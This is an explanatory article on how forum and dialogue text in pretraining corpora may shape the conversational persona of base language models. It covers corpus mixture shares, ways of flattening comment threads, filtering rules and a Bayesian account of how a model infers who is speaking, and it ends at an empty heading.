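# Forum and dialogue data as a source of conversational persona in base language models

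## What base models, forum data and conversational persona are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and then train it further to play a helpful assistant, as in ChatGPT. Researchers call the model between these two steps a base model. A good base model can already answer questions, argue, joke and hold a conversation. Its training text contains many conversations, often from discussion forums, so forums are an obvious possible source of this ability. But the text also includes articles, stories, help pages and, in recent years, chats written by other AI systems.

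### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to give each possible next token a probability. For a document made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training lowers the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

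where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The sum shrinks when the model gives more probability to the token that really came next. Nothing in the formula marks a question as a thing to answer. Where questions in the training text usually precede answers, the model learns to answer. Where they precede more questions, as on an exam paper, it learns to write more questions. To produce text, software picks a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

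Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential recipe, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT from GPT-3, its large 2020 model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those replies. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the first model to produce outputs that the second scored highly. The contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

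The main run of this extra training for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This is an inference from the small share of compute and data involved, and the announcement includes no experiment that tests it in isolation. If it is right, much of an assistant's skill in conversation must come from the pretraining text.

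Developers have since made the two stages less distinct. Many now add midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture that often includes questions with answers and instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion of midtraining and another 50 or 100 billion to let the model handle longer texts. The later phases aim partly at instruction following but still count as training the base model, so a recent base model may have been deliberately trained to do what people ask. Continued pretraining is different, and here it is mostly a research tool. Researchers train an existing model further on a chosen body of text, with the same next-token objective, and look at what changed.

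The behaviour of base models varies accordingly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a test in which several open base models were given questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output tried to answer, however poorly, or just continued the text. With no formatting around the question, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the paper calls "a nearly pure base model", answered least often. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a suitable template. The term "base model" therefore refers to a stage of training, and models at that stage can respond quite differently to the same question.

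### One prompt, three continuations

The table shows continuations of the question "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" when only the text around it changes. The continuations are invented, but each follows the conventions of a format common on the web or in AI products.

| Text around the question | A likely continuation | What tends to come after |
|---|---|---|
| A thread title, a username and a time of posting | "Freezer for an hour, then snap it off. Do NOT iron it, I ruined my nan's good one that way." | Another user defends the iron, and the first poster reports back |
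| The letter Q before the question and the letter A after it | "Scrape off the loose wax with a blunt knife. Cover the stain with brown paper and press with a warm iron." | A second answer, or a new question |
| A label for the user before the question and a label for an AI assistant after it | "Happy to help! Let the wax harden first, then lift off what you can. What fabric is the tablecloth?" | The user's label again, and the user's reply |

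The model's parameters are the same in all three rows. The surrounding text changes which continuations are probable, and so changes the advice, the tone and the number of speakers. Without surrounding text, the model has to infer the format from the question alone, so its output depends on the kinds of page where such questions usually appeared in the training data.

*How language models are trained* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching resource, includes a real output from Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from the French company Mistral. Given the prompt "List three causes of World War I.", the model continued it as a page from a homework-help site, with the name and ID number of the person asking, a time in November 2013, the number of answers and the name of the person who had answered.

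GPT-3 did similar things. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it produced a list of further questions, including how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was trying to guess the pattern of "text on a random webpage". But it did answer questions when the prompt's format made answers the likely continuation. Given a news article followed by three numbered questions, it wrote three numbered answers, although the first was wrong.

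In one GPT-3 sample, the reply to a forum-style question changed genre partway through. The prompt opened with "ELI5", short for "explain like I'm five" and the name of a popular Reddit forum, and asked about the lump people feel in the chest under stress. The reply began with the label "ANSWER:" and a chatty promise not to get too far into the weeds. A few sentences later it included the phrase "the goal of this article" and continued in the style of a health page, with lists of causes. The researchers selected these samples by hand to show a range of tasks, so the samples are good evidence that such behaviour occurs but can't show how often.

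A base model can also write the user's next turn, because that is the text most likely to follow a finished reply in a transcript. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an Anthropic interface that used this tendency, ending the reply when the model wrote the label that opens the human's turn. Without such a stop signal, the model can go on writing both parts.

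A model that answers fluently may still be poor at writing what the user would say next. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tested this by having Qwen3.5 models write the user's turn after an assistant's answer. On a set of school maths problems, the 27-billion-parameter model repeated the original question every time. On a set of hard science questions, the 9-billion-parameter model wrote a genuine follow-up in 13.1% of cases, such as a complaint that the problem had never stated a distance the answer relied on.

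### Kinds of forum and dialogue data

Forum data means public posts and replies from sites such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and Hacker News. Dialogue data means any text in which speakers take turns, including forum data, chat logs, interviews and subtitles. An article normally has one author, who decides what to say before anyone can object. Each of the main conversational sources preserves something that articles written this way leave out.

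| Source | Form | What it records that an article usually does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit threads | A post with branching replies, on almost any subject | Votes, open disagreement, personal experience, jokes among strangers |
| Stack Exchange | One question with competing answers | What the asker did not know, and which answers readers voted for |
| Ubuntu IRC | Live text chat in channels about the Ubuntu operating system | Quick turns, half-formed questions, problem-solving by trial and error |
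| Hacker News comments | Comment trees under a submitted link | Criticism of a text by its readers, and replies to that criticism |
| Film, television and video subtitles | Spoken lines, often without speakers' names | Short spoken turns, though scriptwriters invented many of them |
| Interviews | A questioner and a person answering | Follow-up questions, unequal roles, first-person accounts |

Several of these sources appear in the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text that the research group EleutherAI built for training language models. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) hoped that Stack Exchange would improve question answering, and valued Hacker News for "high quality dialogue and debate on niche topics". They included the Ubuntu logs for their spontaneity, which other social media lack, and saw film subtitles as a source of natural dialogue. In *Datasheet for the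 Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) suggested both Stack Exchange and the Ubuntu logs as a basis for chatbots. People who assemble corpora have long expected forum text to make models better at conversation, but testing this would require comparing models trained with and without it.

A site can record information, such as votes, that never reaches the model as text. For the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, Gao and colleagues kept at most three answers per question, each with at least three upvotes, and left out the scores. The resulting text contains answers that readers liked and almost none that they disliked, with no sign that readers voted. OpenWebText2, another part of the Pile, uses Reddit votes to choose which outside web pages to include, but it collects only the linked pages, not the Reddit threads about them.

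Forum votes can also influence an assistant through models trained to rank replies. Askell and colleagues trained such models first on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, then on smaller sets of human preferences. If developers use a ranking model to score replies in reinforcement learning, the judgement of forum readers shapes the assistant during post-training, and this effect would be absent from the base model.

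### What counts as conversational persona

A conversational persona is the set of traits, tone and stance that a model's replies show consistently in a given kind of conversation. The definition is limited to a given kind of conversation because a prompt can change the persona so much. *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes how minor changes to the opening text and its examples produced confident, insecure, kindly and arrogant versions of the same assistant. Asking what a base model is like in conversation therefore makes little sense without specifying the text that came before the reply.

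Researchers can observe and score three parts of a persona in the replies. Tone covers how formal, warm, earnest or flippant a reply is, including any jokes or swearing. Stance towards the other speaker covers whether the reply agrees, corrects, mocks, thanks or asks something back. Assistant-like behaviour means taking up the request, staying with it, giving usable help and stopping when the answer is complete. These parts can vary independently. A Stack Exchange answer may be very useful but rather curt, while a sympathetic forum reply may contain no help at all. GPT-3's list of extra questions about crime and ex-girlfriends was not hostile, but it failed completely as assistance.

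Persona can also be seen in a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models play up to 275 characters each, from consultant to ghost, and recorded these activations. The direction along which the activations varied most ran from fantastical characters to ones close to the usual assistant. The researchers repeated the work with personality traits and found calm, methodical and conscientious at the assistant's end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

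The base version of one of these models, Gemma 2 27B, gave almost the same main directions, and Lu and colleagues conclude that such distinctions probably come from the pretraining text. But the base model was processing replies that the post-trained version had written. The measurement therefore shows that the base model represents the difference between a consultant and a ghost, but is weaker evidence of which one it would play unprompted. Lu and colleagues also found that strengthening the assistant direction in base models mainly favoured helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. This fits the theory in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that models learn to simulate many speakers in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them. Neither work traces the helpful characters to particular documents.

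The central question is which of these traits come from forum text and which come from other web text, AI-written text or the prompt. An experiment at Anthropic shows why these sources are hard to separate. Askell and colleagues turned pretrained models into passable assistants using only a prompt of 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. This caution presumably came from what the pretraining text, mostly filtered web pages and internet books, associates with the polite and helpful character in the prompt. The association could equally have come from forum regulars telling a stranger not to try something, from advice columns or from robots in novels. AI-written chats are an unlikely source for a model from 2021, but for a model released today, researchers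 have to rule them out before they can attribute the caution to forums.

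## How forum threads and chats enter a training corpus

Developers can download a forum's archive and add it to the corpus as a separate source, as EleutherAI did with Stack Exchange and Hacker News for the Pile. Forum pages also turn up in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in most large corpora. Forums influence a corpus indirectly as well, when developers use forum votes to decide which other pages to keep. Published corpus tables show forum text only where it is a separate source, so they understate how much of it a model has processed.

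### Disclosed shares of conversation

Google's 2022 models have the highest disclosed shares of forum and dialogue data. Half of the pretraining data for LaMDA, a dialogue model, came from public forums, according to the data appendix of *LaMDA* (2022). This half contained 1.12 billion dialogues with about 12 utterances each. Another 12.5% of the data came from programming pages such as Q&A sites and tutorials. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) compares nine training mixtures and also puts Google's PaLM at 50%, though this figure is second-hand. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists 28% conversations and 2% forums for another Google model.

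Most other developers used much less. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's model drew 2% of its training tokens from Stack Exchange and had no Reddit source. Meta's earlier OPT model trained on a Reddit archive, Hacker News and film subtitles, among other data, but *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gives only the total of 180 billion tokens, not Reddit's share. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of about three trillion tokens, including 89 billion from Reddit.

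The Allen Institute for AI, which built Dolma, has since used forum material in midtraining as well. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training the OLMo 2 models on a small set of Stack Exchange questions and answers at that stage. The midtraining mixture in *Olmo 3* includes a synthetic question set called Reddit To Flashcards. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus limited to public-domain and openly licensed text, which includes Stack Exchange and Ubuntu's chat logs.

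| Corpus or model | Year | Conversational sources and their share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2021 | Stack Exchange 5.13%, Ubuntu IRC 0.88%, Hacker News 0.62% | Gao and colleagues |
| GLaM | 2022 | Conversations 28%, forums 2% | Du and colleagues |
| LaMDA | 2022 | Dialogues from public forums 50% | *LaMDA* |
| PaLM | 2022 | Conversation 50% | *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* |
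| OPT | 2022 | Reddit, Hacker News and film subtitles; no shares given | Zhang and colleagues |
| LLaMA | 2023 | Stack Exchange 2% | Touvron and colleagues |
| Falcon | 2023 | Reddit, Stack Overflow, Hacker News, IRC and YouTube subtitles, together 5% | *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* |
| Dolma | 2024 | Reddit 2.9% | Soldaini and colleagues |
| OLMo 2, midtraining only | 2025 | Stack Exchange 1.7% to 2.5%, depending on the length of the run | *OLMo-Detect* |
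| Common Pile | 2025 | Stack Exchange, and Ubuntu IRC since 2004 | *The Common Pile v0.1* |
| Olmo 3, midtraining only | 2025 | Reddit To Flashcards 5.9% | *Olmo 3* |

These percentages are only roughly comparable. The three forum and chat sources in the Pile add up to 6.6%, yet the Falcon comparison puts the Pile's conversational share at 10%. Most of the gap seems to come from definitions. Gao and colleagues measured their shares in bytes, and text from Stack Exchange and IRC breaks into more tokens per byte than ordinary prose. Converting to tokens raises the total to about 7.7%, and adding film and YouTube subtitles brings it to almost exactly 10%. The Dolma figure is a share of the collected text, and a developer who trains on Dolma may sample Reddit at a higher or lower rate.

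The same comparison gives GPT-3 a conversational share of zero because its developers added no separate forum source. The crawl still contains forum pages, and GPT-3 could answer an "ELI5" question in the voice of a Reddit commenter, at least for a few sentences. Gao and colleagues found that one of the most frequent 13-word sequences in Common Crawl was an instruction from standard forum software to select a forum to visit, which occurred around 180,000 times.

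Several of the best-known commercial models are missing from the table. Soldaini and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disclosed little or nothing about the data behind GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude, not even the size of the corpus. The developers of Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen released the model weights but not the training data. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) made a similar complaint about Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose documentation describes the data coarsely if at all. Outsiders therefore can't check claims about how much of the training data for these models came from forums.

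### What a mixture weight does

A mixture weight is the share of training tokens that developers draw from one source. It can differ a great deal from the source's share of the collected text. If a source holds $n_i$ tokens and has weight $w_i$, and training runs for $N$ tokens, then the average number of passes over that source is

$$e_i = \frac{w_i N}{n_i}.$$

GLaM shows how large the difference can be. Du and colleagues collected 174 billion tokens of conversations and gave them a weight of 0.28. They collected 247 billion tokens of forums and gave them a weight of 0.02. Dividing one rate by the other gives

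$$\frac{0.28/174}{0.02/247} \approx 20,$$

so training drew any given conversation token about 20 times as often as any given forum token. In every 100 billion tokens of training, the model processed 28 billion from conversations, or 16% of that collection, and 2 billion from forums, or 0.8%. Wikipedia, with 3 billion tokens and a weight of 0.06, went round twice. Had the developers sampled in proportion to size, forums would have supplied about 15% of the training text and conversations 11%.

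Du and colleagues weighted each component by how well it performed in a smaller model, while keeping small sources such as Wikipedia from being repeated too often. The "conversations" were public social media exchanges that Google researchers had already used for an earlier chatbot. The two collections may therefore have looked much alike to a reader, and a list of sources without weights would have made forums seem more important.

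Repetition can also make a small source count for more. The Pile's recipe makes two passes over Stack Exchange, Ubuntu IRC and Hacker News for each pass over its Common Crawl portion. According to the figures in *OLMo-Detect*, OLMo 2's Stack Exchange set, which has only 1.26 billion tokens, appears once in the 50-billion-token midtraining sample, twice in the 100-billion sample and four times in the 300-billion sample, where its share still falls to 1.68%. Falcon's developers refused to repeat any data for fear of memorisation, so they used 168 billion of their 170 billion conversation tokens, which made up 5% of a 3.5-trillion-token corpus.

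Benchmark results gave developers little reason to use a larger share of conversation. Falcon's team trained small models in which conversation replaced between 1% and 100% of the web text, and found no significant gain in average accuracy at any level. They kept some conversation anyway, partly because people increasingly used such models for chat. *OLMoE* (2024), the report on another Allen Institute model, also reports no consistent gains from adding Reddit and a set of instruction data. The benchmarks mostly consisted of questions with a right answer, on subjects such as science or common sense, so a model could become warmer, ruder or better at taking turns without its score changing.

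### Turning a comment tree into a sequence

On Reddit, readers can reply to a post or to any comment below it, so one post can start several conversations. Thread flattening converts this tree of replies into the single sequence of tokens that a language model needs. In this invented thread, P is the post and the other letters are comments.

| Label | Replies to | Votes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
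| P | | 40 | My washing machine is 12 years old and stops mid-cycle. Repair or replace? |
| A | P | 12 | Depends on the fault. Does it still fill? |
| B | A | 3 | Fills, then goes quiet. |
| C | B | 5 | Door lock, probably. Cheap part, ten minutes. |
| D | A | −6 | "Depends", says every repairman with a mortgage. |
| E | P | 31 | Replace it. Mine flooded the kitchen the year after. |

Three conversations run from the top of this tree to the bottom: P, A, B, C; P, A, D; and P, E. Flattening determines how many times the model has to predict each comment, and which text comes before it. For a comment $c$, call these $k(c)$ and $V(c)$. The loss on the thread is then

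$$L = -\sum_{c} k(c)\,\log p_\theta\big(c \mid V(c)\big).$$

The simplest approach is to write out all three conversations in full. $k$ is then 3 for P and 2 for A, so the model processes nine texts instead of the thread's original six. In a thread with a thousand replies, the post would appear hundreds of times. Gao and colleagues rejected this method for Hacker News because it produces so many near-duplicates.

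For OPT, Zhang and colleagues kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which shrank the Reddit data by about 66%. In the example, they would keep A, B and C and discard both D, which readers disliked, and E, which readers liked best. The training data would then not show that anyone had given different advice. Choosing long chains also favours exchanges that people continued, whether they were fixing a washing machine or arguing.

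As a compromise, Gao and colleagues followed one line of replies down from every top-level comment on Hacker News, choosing at each step the reply with the most replies of its own. In the example, this keeps A, B and C as one chain and E as another, and loses only D. They also included the author of each comment and put markers between the chains. The author names identify returning speakers, which helps a model trained on this text learn that the person in B is the one who asked for help in P.

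*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes a way to keep every branch of a thread. The BlenderBot models used 1.5 billion Reddit examples, each consisting of one comment to predict and the thread leading up to it. The example thread would yield five of these. $k$ is then 1 for every comment, and D comes after P and A, exactly the texts its author was answering. This format adds text for the model to process, with 88.8 billion tokens of context for 56.8 billion tokens of replies. The developers also cut each context and each reply at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so long arguments never appeared in full.

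Falcon's developers found a way to avoid most of the extra reading. It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote the thread out depth first, finishing each branch before starting the next. The example becomes P, A, B, C, D, E.
2. They applied a mask, a table that blocks attention between chosen pairs of tokens. Each comment can draw on its own earlier words and on the comments above it in its branch. D can use P and A but not B or C, and E can use only P.
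3. They numbered positions by depth in the tree, so that D sits directly below A, just as B does.

The result is the same $k$ and $V$ as in the BlenderBot examples, with P appearing only once. The solution is elegant, but *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* mentions cursory experiments that found no benefit on tasks given without worked examples. Again, these tests would not have measured whether the model had become better at following a conversation.

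### Dolma's test of single comments against threads

Soldaini and colleagues compared three ways of formatting Reddit data. The first made every post and comment a separate document. The second combined a thread's comments into a dialogue and kept the post as a separate document. The third put the post and all its comments into one document. The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens, keeping the architecture and training the same, and scored them on eight sets of questions about science, reading and common sense, with no examples in the prompt.

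Single comments did best. Soldaini and colleagues suspected that the artificial formatting used to join comments harmed training, but left the question for later work. If they were right, the result reflects the labels and separators more than the dialogue itself, and a cleaner format might have done better. The models were also small, and they were scored on ranking possible answers instead of writing replies. The experiment gives a good reason to use single comments to raise benchmark scores, but it doesn't show which format trains a model to converse better.

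What a model could learn from the sneer in D depends heavily on this choice.

| Treatment of the thread | Text before D | How D appears |
|---|---|---|
| Longest chain | D is missing | The thread looks friendly throughout |
| BlenderBot examples or Falcon's mask | P, A | A jibe at the person who wrote A |
| Whole thread written depth first, without a mask | P, A, B, C | Possibly a jibe at C, who was being useful |
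| Single comments | None | A jibe at nobody in particular |

Dolma's other filters make its Reddit text even less conversational. The team dropped comments shorter than 500 characters (about 80 words) and posts shorter than 400, which would remove everything in the washing-machine thread. The remaining documents average about 900 characters, so they resemble short essays or long anecdotes more than banter. The team also removed comments with fewer than three votes, partly because low scores are common deep in a thread. Back-and-forth exchanges happen in those deep replies, so this rule disproportionately removes later turns. Other rules excluded deleted posts, adult content and more than 26,000 subreddits (Reddit's individual forums).

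A model trained on this version of Reddit could still pick up the site's vocabulary, opinions and ways of telling a story. But it would have to learn how people answer each other from other data, because the text before each comment is missing. The 2.9% in the table is therefore a different kind of data from the 50% in LaMDA, which consisted of whole dialogues.

### Question pages and chat logs

Stack Exchange pages are easier to flatten, because the answers are listed one after another under a single question. For LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues used the 28 largest sites and sorted the answers from highest score to lowest. The paper doesn't mention including the scores in the text, but the order carries some of the same information. A model can learn that the first answer tends to be the most complete and that weaker ones follow. The Common Pile keeps the answers in the order they appear on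 the site.

Gao and colleagues put the letter Q before each question and the letter A before each answer because they had seen that GPT-3 could pick up a task from the layout of its prompt. This produced 15.6 million documents in the same format from 365 sites, so a base model trained on them has many well-received answers to imitate when a prompt uses those labels.

The Allen Institute used a stricter filter for OLMo 2's midtraining. *OLMo-Detect* describes the filter as requiring an accepted answer, at least three votes for the question and at least five for the answer. In the text that passes, people ask sensible questions and get answers that satisfy them. The filter removes questions that nobody could answer, and it also removes replies that told the asker to read the manual, unless enough readers voted for them.

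In live chat such as IRC, everyone in a channel types into the same stream, with no reply tree, and two or three conversations may overlap. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues joined a week of each Ubuntu channel into a single document, with an average size of about 545 KiB. They put the date before each day's log but removed message times and system messages, including notices that a user had joined, left or changed name. The resulting text doesn't show whether a reply took two seconds or an hour, and a model may treat someone who changed nickname as two people. But the interleaving preserves the need to infer from the words alone who is answering whom, which the Reddit formats remove.

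### Reddit votes as a filter for other pages

Reddit has influenced training data even when developers excluded all of its comments. OpenAI used Reddit votes on links to select the pages of WebText, the corpus used to train GPT-2. OpenWebText2, part of the Pile, is a public counterpart. To build it, Gao and colleagues collected the links in all Reddit posts up to April 2020 and kept those whose posts had a combined score of at least three. This filter and the removal of duplicates reduced the set from about 69.5 million pages to 17.1 million.

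OpenWebText2 makes up 10% of the Pile, more than Stack Exchange, Hacker News and Ubuntu IRC together. Gao and colleagues also used it as a model of good text for filtering Common Crawl. Following a method from GPT-3, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish OpenWebText2 from ordinary Common Crawl pages by their single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Pages that resembled OpenWebText2 were more likely to be kept, but a random element let in some low-scoring ones. At the setting they chose, they kept 23.9% of the pages. The resulting text makes up another 18% of the Pile, so Reddit votes helped select more than a quarter of the corpus, even though it contains no Reddit threads.

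This influence doesn't necessarily make a model sound like Reddit, because people tend to link to things they want to discuss, which are often articles. Gao and colleagues print two random samples from OpenWebText2, and both are news reports, one on an election in Catalonia and the other on digital currencies. Two samples are weak evidence, but a classifier trained on such pages would probably score an article higher than the comments underneath it.

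Other developers chose trusted examples that were even less like conversation. For part of LLaMA's web text, Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier on pages that Wikipedia cites and discarded pages that did not resemble them. For GLaM, Du and colleagues used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and they give comment and forum pages as their example of low quality. Their filter was likely to remove forum pages from the crawl, but they drew 28% of the training mixture from a separate collection of conversations, so they evidently wanted conversation only in a form they had selected themselves.

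Li and colleagues put the choice of filter to a more systematic test. In their benchmark, DCLM, everyone starts from the same pool of Common Crawl text and trains with the same recipe, so a difference in scores must come from the choice of data. They compared filters based on:

- how many other pages link to a document;
- whether its content repeats that of other documents;
- numerical summaries of its meaning, known as embeddings;
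- a language model's opinion of whether the document is helpful;
- how easily a language model can predict the text.

A simple classifier that used pairs of words selected training text better than more elaborate ones, provided the researchers chose its good and bad examples carefully. For a model with seven billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens, changing only the filter raised accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 35% to 44%. Human judgements of quality were of limited use in choosing training text.

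The examples matter so much because the classifier learns what counts as quality only from them. If the good examples are clear answers to questions, it will select pages that read like answers, including many that never appeared on a forum. Training on such pages could give a base model a helpful, explanatory manner even when the corpus tables list no forum data. This effect is plausible but untested, since Li and colleagues measured performance on exams and other tasks, not manner. *OLMoE* attributes the DCLM data's strong MMLU scores to its creators having tuned it for MMLU and similar tests.

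DCLM's final dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, selected from a pool of 240 trillion, and OLMo 2 and OLMoE both used versions of it. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web text, has 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in the broader FineWeb corpus. An educational filter probably keeps lessons more often than chats, and patient forum answers more often than jokes, but these totals can't confirm that because they don't separate conversation from articles. Measuring how much conversation is lost would require a labelled sample of forum pages and a count of how many pass each filter.

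### What cleaning does to forum pages in the crawl

Some cleaning rules remove conversational text. Soldaini and colleagues deleted any paragraph in Dolma's web text that exactly matched one elsewhere, and they treated every line break as the end of a paragraph. A one-line reply such as "Thanks, that fixed it" therefore counted as a duplicate if the same line appeared on another page. The rule removed 18.7% of paragraphs. Most were presumably menus and bylines, but the rule can also remove courtesies from help threads, because people often repeat them word for word.

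Another of Dolma's rules removed paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, and it marked 22.7% of all characters for deletion. Such paragraphs include headings and menu items, but also many casual replies. Falcon's developers removed like counters, the crawl's equivalent of votes, along with navigation buttons. These rules make sense for web pages in general, and Dolma's quality filters improved scores in tests on small models. Applied to a forum, the rules leave longer, tidier posts with less evidence of how readers received them.

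Falcon's team also searched the crawl for conversation so they could use more of it. They first trained classifiers to recognise it, but these often relied on accidental features of their training examples. Looking for alternating turns between users worked better. The team used similarly simple rules to find arguments, and models trained on the text from these searches scored significantly higher on tasks without worked examples. But such text was very scarce, and they had begun training the main models before they finished processing the crawl, so Falcon's training mixture did not prioritise it.

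## How predicting threads teaches a model to play speakers

The next post in a forum thread depends on who writes it. Under a question about a failing hard drive, a technician may ask for the error message, a joker may recommend a hammer, and someone in a foul mood may ask why the poster never made backups. The training text rarely labels which of them is about to speak, but the thread contains clues. Pretraining rewards a model for using these clues because they can help it give more probability to the words that actually follow.

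The idea can be written as a mixture over speakers:

$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(u \mid c, z).$$

Here $u$ is the reply, $c$ is the thread so far, and $z$ is the type of speaker, which is not stated in the text. The term $p(z \mid c)$ is the probability that the next speaker is of type $z$, given the thread, and $p(u \mid c, z)$ is the probability that such a speaker would write $u$ at this point. The left-hand side is therefore the average of $p(u \mid c, z)$ over all types, weighted by how likely each type is to reply next. A type can be as broad as "expert" or as narrow as one particular person in a bad mood.

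The first term follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z)\, p(c \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, p(c \mid z')}.$$

The prior, $p(z)$, is the share of replies in the training text that come from speakers of type $z$. The likelihood, $p(c \mid z)$, is the probability of a thread like this one among the threads where such speakers reply.

### A worked example

Suppose a corpus contains only experts, jokers and hostile users. All the numbers here are invented.

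| Next speaker | Prior | Likelihood of a careful technical question | Probability after the question | Likelihood of an insulting post | Probability after the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Joker | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| Hostile user | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

For the careful question, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18, 0.05 and 0.02. Dividing these by their sum, 0.25, gives posterior probabilities of 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08. Jokers are the largest group in the corpus, but they rarely reply to careful questions, so the most likely speaker is an expert. After the insult, the probability of an expert is close to zero.

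Suppose experts give a helpful reply 90% of the time, jokers 20% and hostile users 5%. The chance of a helpful reply is then 69% after the careful question and 17% after the insult. A model that ignored the thread would predict the prior of 38% in both cases. Its average loss when predicting whether replies to careful questions are helpful would be 0.82, compared with 0.62 for a model that inferred the speaker. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss, so it favours internal mechanisms that make the inference possible.

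The words of the reply are also evidence of who is speaking, so a single word near the start can decide the speaker. If experts begin a reply to the careful question with "lol" 1% of the time, jokers 30% and hostile users 10%, then seeing "lol" raises the probability of a joker from 0.20 to 0.80. Since software samples the opening word like any other, about one generated reply in 13 would begin with "lol" and would probably continue as a joke, even though an expert was the most likely speaker given the prompt.

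A base model therefore has a distribution of voices. The corpus sets the prior over these voices, and the prompt selects among them. If the corpus had 60% experts, 30% jokers and 10% hostile users, the probability that the speaker is an expert after the same insulting post would be 0.20 instead of 0.06. The prior also depends on the mixture weights. GLaM sampled conversations heavily, so the speakers in them had more influence on the prior than the size of the collection would suggest.

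The format of the data also matters. A model trained on single Reddit comments, like those in Dolma, can learn to recognise a joker from the opening words of a joke, but it cannot learn which posts attract jokers, because the comments are separated from the posts they reply to.

### Inferring the author from the text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on artificial text whose authorship he knew. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one author and doesn't mention the author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small neural network to predict them.

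A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy by the fifth token of a new article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A articles, the network wrote type A text 89% of the time. These results match his paper's two claims, that language models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next. It makes little sense to ask what the network believes about the encyclopedia's facts, because the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself and only the individual authors the network imitates have consistent beliefs.

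As evidence from real text, Andreas cited a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a very high or very low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Product reviews resemble forum posts, since both are short texts by strangers who disagree, but an opinion of a product is only a very small part of a persona.

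Prompts can select for honesty in a similar way. Andreas discusses a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, the figure fell below 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions. Even with the professor prompt, 42% of answers were not truthful, and Andreas says such results cover only narrow aspects of belief and intention.

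None of Andreas's cases involves a thread, where inferring the author is harder because the next post often comes from someone new. The earlier posts show what their own authors are like but only indirectly suggest who will join them. If the original poster returns, as in the washing-machine thread, the model can use everything that person wrote before, but if a stranger replies, it has to rely on what kind of person answers such a post. A few paragraphs of an article usually establish its author for the rest of the text, while in a thread the model has to infer the author again with every reply. That is a good reason to expect forum text to give a model a lot of practice at inferring speakers, though his evidence doesn't test this.

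### Role play without a fixed character

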